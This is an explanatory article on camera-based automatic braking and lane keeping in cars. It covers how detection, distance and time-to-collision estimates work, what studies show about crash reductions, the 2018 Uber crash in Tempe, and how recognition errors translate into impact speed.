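# Camera-based automatic braking and steering in cars, and the risks when the image is corrupted

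## What automatic braking and steering systems do, and what cameras contribute

Many cars on sale today can brake or steer without a command from the driver. Engineers call these functions advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). Most rely at least in part on a camera behind the windscreen and on software called a neural network, which picks out vehicles, people and lane markings in the camera's images. The driver remains in charge and has to watch the road, so a car with these systems is not self-driving.

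Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it judges a collision imminent, is now close to universal on new cars in the United States. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit it to at least 95% of their new cars, SUVs, pickups and vans. They have now met the last stage of that pledge, for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The IIHS, or Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US motor insurers, brokered the pledge with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). To qualify, a system needed only to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better, but buyers cannot tell how much better from a specification sheet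 that just lists "AEB".

### The systems and the driver's share of the work

| System | What it controls | When it acts | What the driver must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | Nothing; it gives an alert | When the time to collision (distance to an object divided by closing speed) becomes short | Brake or steer |
| AEB | The brakes, briefly | When a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough | All of the driving |
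| Adaptive cruise control | Accelerator and brakes, to hold a set speed and a gap to the car ahead | For as long as the driver leaves it on | Steer, watch the road, brake in an emergency |
| Lane keeping | Steering, to hold the car within the lane it has recognised | Near a lane line, or continuously | Watch the road, control the speed, correct the steering |
| Partial automation | Steering and speed together | For as long as the driver leaves it on | Supervise constantly and take over at once |

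Lane keeping comes in two forms. Lane keeping assistance nudges the car back when it drifts towards a line, while lane centring steers all the time. Lane departure warning, an older system, only alerts the driver.

AEB began with the simplest case, a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Manufacturers have since extended it to pedestrians, cyclists and crossing traffic, with uneven results. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) reports that AAA, the American motoring association, drove four 2026 models with intersection AEB through 74 runs on a closed course. All four avoided every collision in a standardised left-turn test. When another vehicle turned into their path, only the Tesla Model Y avoided it; the Chevrolet Equinox, Ford Explorer and Hyundai Tucson did not. The Tucson also failed to respond when the driver turned left without signalling. The same car may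 therefore brake in one situation and not in another that looks much the same to the driver.

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. Warnings, AEB and lane keeping assistance belong to Level 0 because they act only briefly. A Level 1 system continuously controls either speed or steering. A Level 2 system, called partial automation, controls both at once under the driver's constant supervision. A Level 3 system does the driving within its operating conditions (the roads, speeds, light and weather its makers designed it for), but the driver must take over on request. A Level 4 system does not need the driver to take over within its operating conditions, and a Level 5 system has no limits on where and when it can drive.

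### What a camera supplies, and what it has to infer

A camera records fine detail in colour, so it is the main source of information about anything that depends on appearance. The system can use shape and texture in the image to distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost of the same height. It can also detect lane lines, which are flat paint that automotive radar can hardly detect. Camera images also show the text and symbols on signs and the colours of traffic lights and brake lights.

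Distance is another matter. An image is flat, so a single camera yields distance only by inference, for instance from the size at which an object appears:

distance = f × H ÷ h

Here f is the focal length of the camera in pixels, H the real height of the object and h its height in the image. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels. An adult 1.7 m tall who is 34 pixels tall in the image is then 50 m away. If the software draws the outline two pixels too short, it calculates 53 m instead. A child 1.2 m tall who is also 34 pixels tall in the image is only 35 m away, but software that assumed an adult's height would place the child at 50 m. The software has to work out speed from changes between successive images, and small errors in each distance can make a large error in the difference. Other ways of estimating distance, such as using the point where an object meets the road or a second camera beside the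 first, also depend on a clear image.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and closing speed directly, from the echo's delay and the shift in its frequency. Radar needs no light and works well in fog, but it separates neighbouring objects poorly, and a stopped car can be hard to tell from a metal sign or a bridge. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. It measures shape and distance well by day or night, and can often pick out lane paint by its brightness. But it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, and it works less well in heavy rain or fog, or when its cover is dirty.

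Car makers combine these sensors in three common ways. Camera-only systems are cheap and simple, but they have no second kind of measurement to rely on when the image is poor. The classic pairing is a camera with radar, which uses the image to classify objects and the radar to measure their distance. Some more expensive cars use lidar as well as a camera and radar.

In the track tests reported in IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), cars with radar did not always brake well at night. IIHS engineers drove eight small SUVs, from model years 2019 to 2022, at a pedestrian target in full darkness, first with high beams and then with low beams. The two best, a Toyota C-HR and a Ford Bronco Sport, used both camera and radar, but three other cars with both did about the same as the two with cameras alone. The one radar-only car, a Volkswagen Taos, did as well as it had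 in daylight, when it was the worst of the eight. Eight cars are too few to show which set of sensors is best, and none of these had lidar.

### How software recognises a pedestrian

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Nobody has written reliable rules for identifying which grids contain a pedestrian, so engineers use examples instead. They collect many road images, and people, often with the help of other software, mark each vehicle, person and sign to produce the training data. A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers. Training software runs an image through the network, compares the output with the marks, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network usually gives good answers on new images that resemble the training data, but its output may be badly wrong on images unlike any it was trained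 on.

Classification means assigning a class, such as "pedestrian" or "truck", to something in the image, and the part of the software that does this is the classifier. Detection also includes finding the objects. A detector gives each object a position, usually a rectangle in the image, along with a class and a confidence score.

The confidence score is a number, commonly between 0 and 1, that expresses how strongly the network's output favours that answer. It is tempting to read 0.9 as "right nine times in ten", but that holds only if engineers have checked the scores against real outcomes, and only for images like those they used in the check. The software acts on scores above some threshold and ignores the rest. (Several more processing steps lie between this and the brakes.)

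The choice of threshold cannot remove all error. Suppose a pedestrian at dusk scores 0.45 and the shadow of a bridge scores 0.50. A threshold of 0.4 accepts both, while a threshold of 0.6 rejects both. No threshold can accept the pedestrian and reject the shadow, because the shadow scores higher. A better network, a better image or a second sensor might distinguish them.

### Missed detection and false activation

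A missed detection occurs when the system fails to recognise a real hazard or recognises it too late. Pedestrians and cyclists are most at risk because they have no bodywork to protect them. Occupants are also at risk when the missed object is a truck or a barrier, or when lane keeping fails to detect the edge of the road.

If AEB fails to detect a hazard, an attentive driver is no worse off than in a car without AEB. But with partial automation, the car may have been doing the routine driving for an hour, and a driver whose attention has wandered may not notice that it has failed to respond.

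False activation is braking or steering for a hazard that is not there. Drivers call false braking "phantom braking". It may throw occupants against their belts, but much of the risk is to following traffic, because the driver behind sees no reason for the car in front to stop. False steering can push a car towards the next lane or oncoming traffic.

Truck drivers have told US regulators about false braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails in a curve, according to *NHTSA*, a November 2026 article in the trucking magazine Land Line. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane. The cases illustrate the hazard, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs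 in cars, because heavy trucks have their own systems.

### How many crashes the systems prevent

The largest body of evidence on automatic emergency braking comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and car manufacturers pool their data. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the partnership and analyzes the data, though the manufacturers help direct the work. PARTS's 2025 study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*, matched nine manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

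The difficulty in such a study is that nobody knows exactly how much each car was on the road. PARTS handled this with a comparison group of crashes that AEB should not affect, namely those in which another vehicle ran into the back of the car. Let S be the number of cars that struck the vehicle in front, and C the number that another vehicle struck from behind. The estimated benefit is then

1 − (S ÷ C with AEB) ÷ (S ÷ C without AEB)

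If 50 cars with AEB struck someone for every 100 that were struck by others, and the two numbers were equal for cars without AEB, the benefit would be 50%. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age, weather, light, speed limit and other factors. For model years from 2020 on, when few cars lacked AEB, it made a further correction to avoid crediting AEB with the general advantages of newer cars.

| Front-to-rear crashes, by worst injury | Reduction with AEB, all model years | Model years 2015–2017 | Model years 2021–2023 |
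|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes, with or without injury | 49.1% | 45.5% | 51.6% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.1% | 44.3% |

The improvement across model years is statistically well supported only in the first row. There were too few crashes with serious or fatal injuries to show a clear trend, and the statistical model failed when PARTS tried to estimate fatal crashes alone.

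If frequent phantom braking caused more drivers to run into the back of cars with AEB, C would rise for those cars and the formula would overstate the benefit. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checked for this using odometer readings from 8.6 million vehicles. Per mile driven, cars with AEB were hit from behind no more often than cars without it, and in some comparisons less often. This is good evidence against a large average harm to following traffic, but the study pools many vehicles, so a fault in one model could easily go unnoticed.

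CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) summarises a study by the University of Michigan and General Motors, which found that AEB reduced injury crashes by 57% on GM vehicles of model years 2020 to 2024. Europa Press' *Los sistemas ADAS reducen hasta un 50% las colisiones por alcance* (2026) describes a US study of August 2026 that covered about 495,000 rear-end crashes and found a 49% lower risk. This second study is probably not independent of the PARTS data, because the details match and the partnership published a new report, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), that same month.

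These percentages don't measure the effect of cameras alone, because PARTS did not separate camera-only AEB from AEB that uses both camera and radar. PARTS also did not know whether a system was on at the time of the crash. It found that AEB prevented a smaller share of crashes in bad weather and on poor road surfaces. Worse images may be part of the reason, but longer braking distances on wet roads may be too.

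The measured benefit is smaller for pedestrians and depends on light. In the 2022 study, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS examined nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes and compared identical 2017–2020 vehicles with and without pedestrian AEB, adjusting for headlight quality and the driver's age and sex. Crash rates were 27% lower with the system, and injury crash rates were 30% lower. Using the almost 650 crashes for which she had lighting details, she found that the odds of a crash were 32% lower in daylight and 33% lower under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night, but no different on unlit roads at night. She also found no reduction where the speed limit was 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. About three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. The result for unlit roads is based on only some of the almost 650 crashes, so it does not prove that the effect was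 zero, but it fits the decline that IIHS measured on its dark track.

PARTS found a smaller overall reduction of 8.5% in injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). The two studies differ in vehicles, methods and the road users they counted, and it is unclear which difference matters most. PARTS could not show that light changed the effect, possibly because it had too few crashes to detect a difference.

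The vehicles Cicchino studied are now old, and systems have improved since. When AAA sent four cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing in the dark, avoidance rose from 0% in its 2019 tests to 60% in 2025, according to WTOP News' *Technology in newer cars is making it a lot safer* (2025). The cars still hit the dummy four times in ten, at a modest speed on a closed course. In preliminary government tests, 2025 models also had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the November 2026 announcement of a proposed delay to its AEB rule.

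Steering systems have shown a much smaller benefit than automatic braking. In crashes where a single vehicle left the road, PARTS found no significant reduction from lane departure warning alone. Adding lane keeping assistance reduced these crashes by 5.3%, and the reduction was 4.4% for cars that also had lane centring. For crashes with moderate or worse injury, the reductions were 9.2% and 10.6%. Many drivers switch lane keeping off, which probably lowers the average reductions.

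IIHS president David Harkey said in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that partial automation can improve safety, though he worried about distraction. Jessica Jermakian, who heads the institute's vehicle research, said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute had found no benefit in its data from adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and that drivers using them are more likely to do other things at the wheel. The two statements are compatible, because Harkey was describing what the systems can do and Jermakian was describing the evidence so far. But partial automation does not yet have a proven benefit to weigh against the risks of a corrupted image, as AEB does.

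## Tracing the path from camera image to braking or steering

Software turns a camera image into braking through a series of calculations, each using the result of the one before. An early error can therefore reach the brakes even if every later step works correctly. Manufacturers arrange the steps differently and publish few details, but the order below is typical of systems that don't use a single neural network for the whole process.

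Most of the steps use the same example, in which a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) towards a stopped car 50 m ahead. The moving car's camera sits 1.2 m above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The stopped car is 1.8 m wide, so it appears 36 pixels wide in the image (1,000 × 1.8 ÷ 50).

### Exposure and image processing

*Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level* (Bernsteiner, 2016) divides a camera into a lens, an imager that turns light into a digital picture, and a signal processing unit that extracts what the assistance systems need. The first decision is how long the imager should collect light. A long exposure helps in the dark but blurs anything that moves across the image. If the car is turning at 20° per second and the exposure lasts 0.02 seconds, the scene shifts by 0.4°, or about 7 pixels, which is a fifth of the stopped car's width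 in the image. A short exposure avoids the blur but leaves a dark image with more random noise.

Cameras usually set the exposure from the preceding images, so a sudden change in light, such as at a tunnel exit, can leave a few images too bright or too dark. A single image can also contain both bright and dark areas. For these reasons, *Vision-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2015) recommends a high dynamic range and at least 10 bits per pixel in each channel, or 1,024 levels of brightness. Once a pixel reaches the top level, any brighter detail is lost, and no later step can restore it.

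The processor then reconstructs colour, reduces noise and compresses the range of brightness to suit the neural network's input. A new version of this processing can change what the network detects even if the network itself is unchanged, so an assessor needs to know which version of each is in use.

### From detections to a track

The detector often produces several overlapping boxes for one object, and the software keeps the best of them. In the example, the output might be the four edges of a box around the stopped car, the class "car" and a score of 0.93.

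A single image is rarely enough to justify emergency braking, so the software builds a track, a record of one object followed across successive images. It predicts where each tracked object should appear in the next image and looks for a new box of similar position, size and perhaps class. If it finds one, it updates the track. If it doesn't, it usually continues the track on prediction alone for a few images before deleting it. It starts a new track for any box that matches no existing one.

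Many systems use a Kalman filter for the update, which combines the prediction with the new measurement and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. The filter smooths out random errors well, but it does much less to reduce an error that repeats in every image, such as one caused by a smear on the windscreen.

These rules also determine how much intermittent detection matters. If the detector finds a pedestrian in only half the images, one system may keep the same track through the gaps, while another may start a new track each time and never collect enough detections to brake. The detector's success rate on single images is therefore a poor predictor of how the whole system will perform.

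### Calculating distance

The previous section calculated distance from an object's real height. Another common method uses the height of the camera. On a flat road,

Z = f × H ÷ y

Here Z is the distance to the object, f is the focal length in pixels, H is the camera's height above the road, and y is the number of image rows between the horizon and the point where the object meets the road. A point on the road is H below the camera and Z ahead of it, and its image is y below the horizon at a focal length of f, so by similar triangles H/Z = y/f. The stopped car's tyres meet the road 24 rows below the horizon, so Z = 1,000 × 1.2 ÷ 24 = 50 m.

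Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003), in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, worked out how accurately this geometry can give distance and closing speed, and drove their adaptive cruise control over thousands of miles of highway. To apply it to a detector's output, the software takes the bottom edge of the box as the point of contact with the road, as in *Real-time Prediction of Automotive Collision Risk from Monocular Video* (2019). The position of that one edge then fixes the distance. If the box ends one row too high, the error depends strongly on how far away the object is:

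| True distance | Rows below the horizon | Calculated distance if the box ends one row too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 120 | 10.1 m |
| 25 m | 48 | 25.5 m |
| 50 m | 24 | 52.2 m |
| 100 m | 12 | 109.1 m |

For small errors, the distance estimate is off by roughly Z² ÷ (f × H) for each row of error, so doubling the distance quadruples the error. The survey *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021) notes that error also grows with the square of distance in methods that use an object's known width, and in pairs of cameras, even with perfect calibration.

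Tests at short range can understate the errors that occur at longer range. In *Forward Vehicle Collision Warning Based on Quick Camera Calibration* (2019), an ordinary dashboard camera measured the distance to cars 5 to 11 m away with errors of 1% or less. But Adrian (2025), in *Monocular Vision Methods for Vehicle Distance Estimation*, an article on a circuit-board supplier's website, reports that the errors in the 2003 paper were about 5% at 44 m and 10% at 90 m. The formula gives the same figures for a one-pixel error with a camera 1.2 m high and a focal length of about 740 pixels.

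A pitching car causes larger errors, because y depends on where the software places the horizon. If the nose dips by 0.2°, everything in the image moves up by 3.5 rows, and without correction the stopped car appears to be 58 m away instead of 50 m. If the nose rises by the same angle, the stopped car appears to be 44 m away. Braking makes the nose dip, so an uncorrected system would overestimate the distance just as the car began to slow. A road that rises ahead also causes an overestimate.

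*Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) puts the error from a 2° pitch at more than 10% at typical following distances. The error can be much larger than that. For a camera 1.2 m high and a car 20 m ahead, an uncorrected 2° dip gives a distance of about 48 m.

Practical systems correct for pitch. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application by the camera supplier Mobileye, describes several ways to find the horizon in each image. The software can extend the lane lines to the point where they meet, track the movement of points on the road, or use a sensor that measures the car's rotation. It then combines the estimates, weighting each by its confidence level. The first two methods need a clear view of the road surface, so poor visibility can weaken the pitch correction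 as well as the detection.

The application also describes how to smooth the result over time. The software tracks the car's real width rather than averaging the distance, because the width stays constant while the distance changes. It estimates the real width from the width of the box and the formula above, refines that estimate with a Kalman filter, and then calculates distance as focal length × real width ÷ width in the image. The filter adjusts the estimate quickly at first but allows only very slow changes after a few seconds of tracking. This suppresses random errors, but if the early images were consistently wrong, the filter will be slow to correct the width.

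The bottom edge of a car is hard to find. By day the software looks for the dark shadow under the car, and at night it looks for the bright strip of road lit by the car's headlights. The software discards the image when shadows or other marks spoil more than half of the image columns it uses.

### Calculating time to collision

Subtracting successive distances gives an unreliable closing speed, but the software can find the time to collision more directly. As the cars approach, the image of the stopped car grows in inverse proportion to its distance. If it grows by a factor s during a time Δt, and the closing speed is constant, then

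time to collision = Δt ÷ (s − 1)

In the derivation, Z is the later distance and v is the closing speed. The earlier distance was Z + vΔt, so s = (Z + vΔt) ÷ Z = 1 + vΔt ÷ Z. Rearranging gives the time to collision, Z ÷ v = Δt ÷ (s − 1). The focal length and the car's real width cancel out. *Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface* likewise states that one camera cannot give distance or speed without further information, but that even an uncalibrated camera can give their ratio.

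*Forward collision warning with a single camera* (Dagan, Mano and colleagues, 2004) describes a warning system built on this principle. The system uses the size and position of vehicles in the image to calculate directly whether the cars are on a collision course and the time to collision.

The weakness of the method is that s is very close to 1 when the images are close together. In the example the correct answer is 2.5 seconds (50 m at 20 m/s). An error of a single pixel in the width of the later box has these effects:

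| Time between images | Growth factor s | Correct result | Later box one pixel too narrow | Later box one pixel too wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.04 | 2.5 s | 9.0 s | 1.5 s |
| 0.5 s | 1.20 | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 2.1 s |

A box that is too narrow delays braking, and one that is too wide can cause false activation. Comparing images taken further apart in time reduces both errors, but the software must have tracked the object for that long. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may not be in view for long enough.

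Pitch causes much less error here, because it moves the whole image of the stopped car up or down and hardly changes its width. It would cause large errors in a system that calculated speed by subtracting one distance from the next. If the nose of the camera's car dipped by 0.2° during the 0.1 seconds between two images, the calculated distance would go from 52 m to 58 m, and the stopped car would seem to be moving away fast.

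Dirt on the windscreen can also cause errors even when the detector finds the stopped car in every image. If the dirt hides one side of the car, the visible part may grow more slowly than the whole car, making s too small and the calculated time to collision too long. The formula also overestimates the time to collision when the car ahead is braking, because the closing speed is increasing.

### Deciding to brake

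The software now compares the path of its own car with the predicted path of each tracked object. An object is on a collision course if it grows in the image while staying in the same direction, and will probably pass clear if it drifts steadily to the side. For each threat, the software calculates the time to collision and often the deceleration needed to avoid it. In the example, stopping within 50 m takes a constant deceleration of 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of full braking on a dry road.

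Most systems warn the driver before they act. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one such system, Volvo's City Safety. It alerts the driver, and brakes by itself if the driver neither brakes nor steers away. In many cars, pressing the accelerator hard or steering sharply also cancels automatic braking, on the assumption that the driver has seen something the software has not. An assessor should find out which actions cancel it, because a startled driver may press the accelerator by mistake.

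If the software decides to brake, it requests a certain deceleration from the brake controller, which builds up brake pressure and keeps the wheels from locking. The controller may receive requests from several systems at once, so its designers have to decide in advance which one takes priority. In the Volvo that the NTSB examined, they had not decided this for one combination of systems, with consequences described below.

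### From lane lines to steering torque

Steering uses the same camera image as braking, but the software looks for different things in it. Dickmanns (2002), a pioneer of vision-guided driving, listed recognising a pair of lane markings as a basic task, used to find the road's curvature and the car's position and direction within the lane. Where there are no markings, the software can use the edge of the road instead.

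A simple description of a lane line, at a distance Z ahead, is

sideways position = a + bZ + cZ² ÷ 2

Here a is the car's current sideways distance from the line, b is the small angle between the line and the car's direction, and c is the curvature, or one divided by the radius of the bend. The software finds the values that best fit the detected line. It does the same for the other line and places the intended path between the two.

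The value of c comes mostly from the far part of the line, which covers few pixels and is the first part to disappear in glare or spray. Suppose a car takes a bend with a radius of 500 m at 30 m/s (67 mph), and the software wrongly treats the road as straight. After one second the car has moved 30² ÷ (2 × 500) = 0.9 m toward the outside of the bend. If the car is 1.8 m wide and started in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, its side has just reached the line.

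An error in b has a similar effect. If the software follows a repaired crack that diverges from the lane line by 1°, the intended path is half a metre off after 30 m.

The software uses the path to calculate how far the wheels should turn, then requests a torque from the electric power steering. Lane keeping assistance also has to determine when to act, and can estimate the time until the car reaches the lane line by dividing the remaining sideways distance by the sideways speed. A car 0.5 m from the line and drifting toward it at 0.25 m/s will reach it in two seconds.

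Designers limit the steering torque so that the driver can overpower it. A sensor in the steering column measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, and the system gives way when that force exceeds a certain level. Using the turn signal usually suspends lane keeping assistance as well. These safeguards help only if the driver notices the error, and in the bend described above the driver had about one second to do so.

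Lane lines also affect braking. Bernsteiner explains that a car with adaptive cruise control uses them to decide which vehicle ahead is in its own lane and to correct the distance calculation on roads that are not flat. A wrongly detected lane line can make the car follow a vehicle in another lane or ignore the one ahead in its own.

### Where the class enters the decision

The class the system assigns to an object affects the car's response at several points, even when the object is solid and in the car's path.

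Software that calculates distance from an object's real size has to assume that size, and vehicles vary too much for one figure to fit them all. The Mobileye application by Stein and colleagues uses width for cars but height for pedestrians, because a pedestrian's outline becomes wider and narrower as they walk and turn.

The software also uses an object's class to predict its motion. It may predict that a vehicle will stay in its lane and that a pedestrian at the kerb may step into the road. If it misclassifies a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, it may predict travel along the road when the person is crossing it.

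Braking limits also differ by object class. The Volvo system the NTSB examined could prevent a collision with another vehicle at a speed difference of up to 31 mph. It could act for pedestrians and cyclists when the car was travelling at up to 43 mph. It could slow the car by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. Software may also require a higher confidence score, or more consecutive images, for some classes than for others.

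Radar has trouble telling a stopped car from a sign or a bridge because all of them approach at the car's own speed. According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Automotive Fusion* (2014), radar signals show little more than an object's presence and distance. Radars have improved since then, but many systems still do not brake hard for a stationary radar return unless the camera also recognises a vehicle or a person there. This prevents a lot of phantom braking, but if a poor image causes the classifier to miss a stopped truck, the car may ignore a correct radar measurement of it.

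### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The best public record of a classification error affecting a car's braking comes from a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road at a place without a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with an experimental system designed to drive it on mapped routes while an operator supervised. It had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras.

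The crash concerns what software does when an object's classification is uncertain, a problem that camera-only cars also face. It is not evidence about cameras in particular, because radar first detected the woman and the later classifications in the NTSB's timeline came from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
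| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds and gradual slowing is due to begin |

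The car detected the woman when it was still more than 100 m away. Its sensors tracked her from then on, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict that she would enter the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Two design choices explain most of this. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane, while an object classed as "other" had no goal and was treated as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. The design also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could project such a person's path from their measured speed, but only while it continued to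 classify them as a pedestrian.

Once the software had recognised the emergency, another rule suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression" and told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of concern about false alarms. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

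The rule applied whenever avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. If the collision was still unavoidable within those limits after the one-second suppression, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. This happened in Tempe, where the car was travelling at 43 mph when suppression began and 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

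A rough calculation shows how much the delay increased the braking needed to stop. When the classification first changed to bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away and could have stopped with a constant deceleration of about 4 m/s². By 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have needed more than 8 m/s². Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 9 m/s² on that road, so immediate full braking would still have made the impact much less severe, even allowing for the time the brakes take to build up force.

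The NTSB determined that the crash was probably caused by the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her mobile phone. She had looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and the agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

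Volvo's AEB was off because Uber and Volvo regarded it as incompatible with the test system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between the systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with AEB on. The car avoided her in 17 and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these are best-case results.

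Uber changed several of these rules before it resumed testing in December 2018. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that the new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, no longer suppressed braking, and braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Volvo's AEB stayed on, and the two companies agreed on which system's braking command would take priority.

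Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the September 2018 software. It reported that the software correctly classified the woman 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber's engineers had already studied this crash before the test. The company also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

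### When one network replaces the chain

The NTSB could explain the crash because Uber's software recorded a class, a predicted path and a planned action at each moment. Some newer systems don't have these separate steps. In what engineers call end-to-end driving, a single neural network takes in camera images and produces either a path for the next few seconds or steering and speed commands.

Developers usually train such a network on recordings of human driving, so that the path it outputs is close to the human driver's. Further training in simulation can expose the network to the results of its own mistakes, which recordings of good driving rarely contain. Vision-language driving systems add a network that has also learned from text, and they may produce a sentence such as "slowing for a cyclist" along with the path.

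A single network has advantages over a chain of separate steps. In a chain, the detector reduces a person to a box and a class, and the later steps receive nothing else from the image. A single network can learn to use a pedestrian's posture or the direction of their gaze. It also needs no hand-written rule like the one that discarded the woman's earlier positions in Tempe. But it may have learned an equally harmful pattern, which engineers cannot find by reading through a list of rules.

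The assessor's work changes accordingly:

| Question | With separate steps | With one network |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software detect the pedestrian? | Read the detector's output | Infer it from the path, unless the network has an extra output for detections |
| What distance did it calculate? | Read the track and check the geometry | The network may not calculate a distance in any readable form |
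| Why did the car not brake? | Compare the class and time to collision with the thresholds | Alter the images, run them again and see when the path changes |
| What needs testing after an update? | The changed part and everything that depends on it | The whole system |

Many end-to-end systems have extra outputs, such as boxes around vehicles on the driver's display. These are useful, but the path need not depend on them, so the network may draw a correct box around a pedestrian and still produce a path that passes through it. Similarly, a vision-language system can produce a plausible written explanation that mentions a cyclist even if the cyclist had no effect on the path. The only way to find out is to remove the cyclist from the images and see whether the path changes.

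A manufacturer can also let an end-to-end network do the routine driving and keep a separate AEB system, with its own detector, tracks and thresholds, that can override the network. The assessor can then still inspect the emergency braking step by step, provided the manufacturer discloses which system has priority and whether the two share a camera.

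## Calculating how much error and delay the car can absorb

A recognition error does harm by making the car brake too late, brake unnecessarily, or leave its lane. An assessor can calculate the size of each effect before testing from a few quantities, such as speed, delay and braking force.

### From late recognition to impact speed

After the camera first shows a recognisable obstacle, the car continues at full speed until the brakes take hold. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration,

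stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car covers 11 m before it starts to slow and 31 m while braking, or 42 m in all. If it recognises the obstacle only at 30 m, it has 19 m left to brake in and hits at about 50 km/h. As long as the brakes take hold before the impact,

impact speed = √(2a × missing distance)

where the missing distance is the stopping distance minus the distance at which the car recognised the obstacle.

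| Distance at recognition | Missing distance | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 42 m | 0 m | 0 km/h |
| 40 m | 2 m | 20 km/h |
| 35 m | 7 m | 38 km/h |
| 30 m | 12 m | 50 km/h |
| 25 m | 17 m | 59 km/h |
| 20 m | 22 m | 68 km/h |

Because impact speed rises with the square root of the missing braking distance, the first missing metres add the most speed. Half a metre is enough for an impact at 10 km/h, and at 30 images a second the car travels 0.74 m between images. A delay of one image can therefore be enough to make the car hit a pedestrian. Even at impact speeds below 5 mph (8 km/h), a pedestrian has a 75% chance of a minor injury and a 1% chance of a serious or worse one, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency's reply to carmakers' objections to its AEB rule.

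The same calculation converts an error in calculated distance into an impact speed. Suppose the software brakes when it calculates that the obstacle is 42 m away, but it overestimates distances by 10%. The obstacle is actually 38 m away, and the car hits it at 28 km/h.

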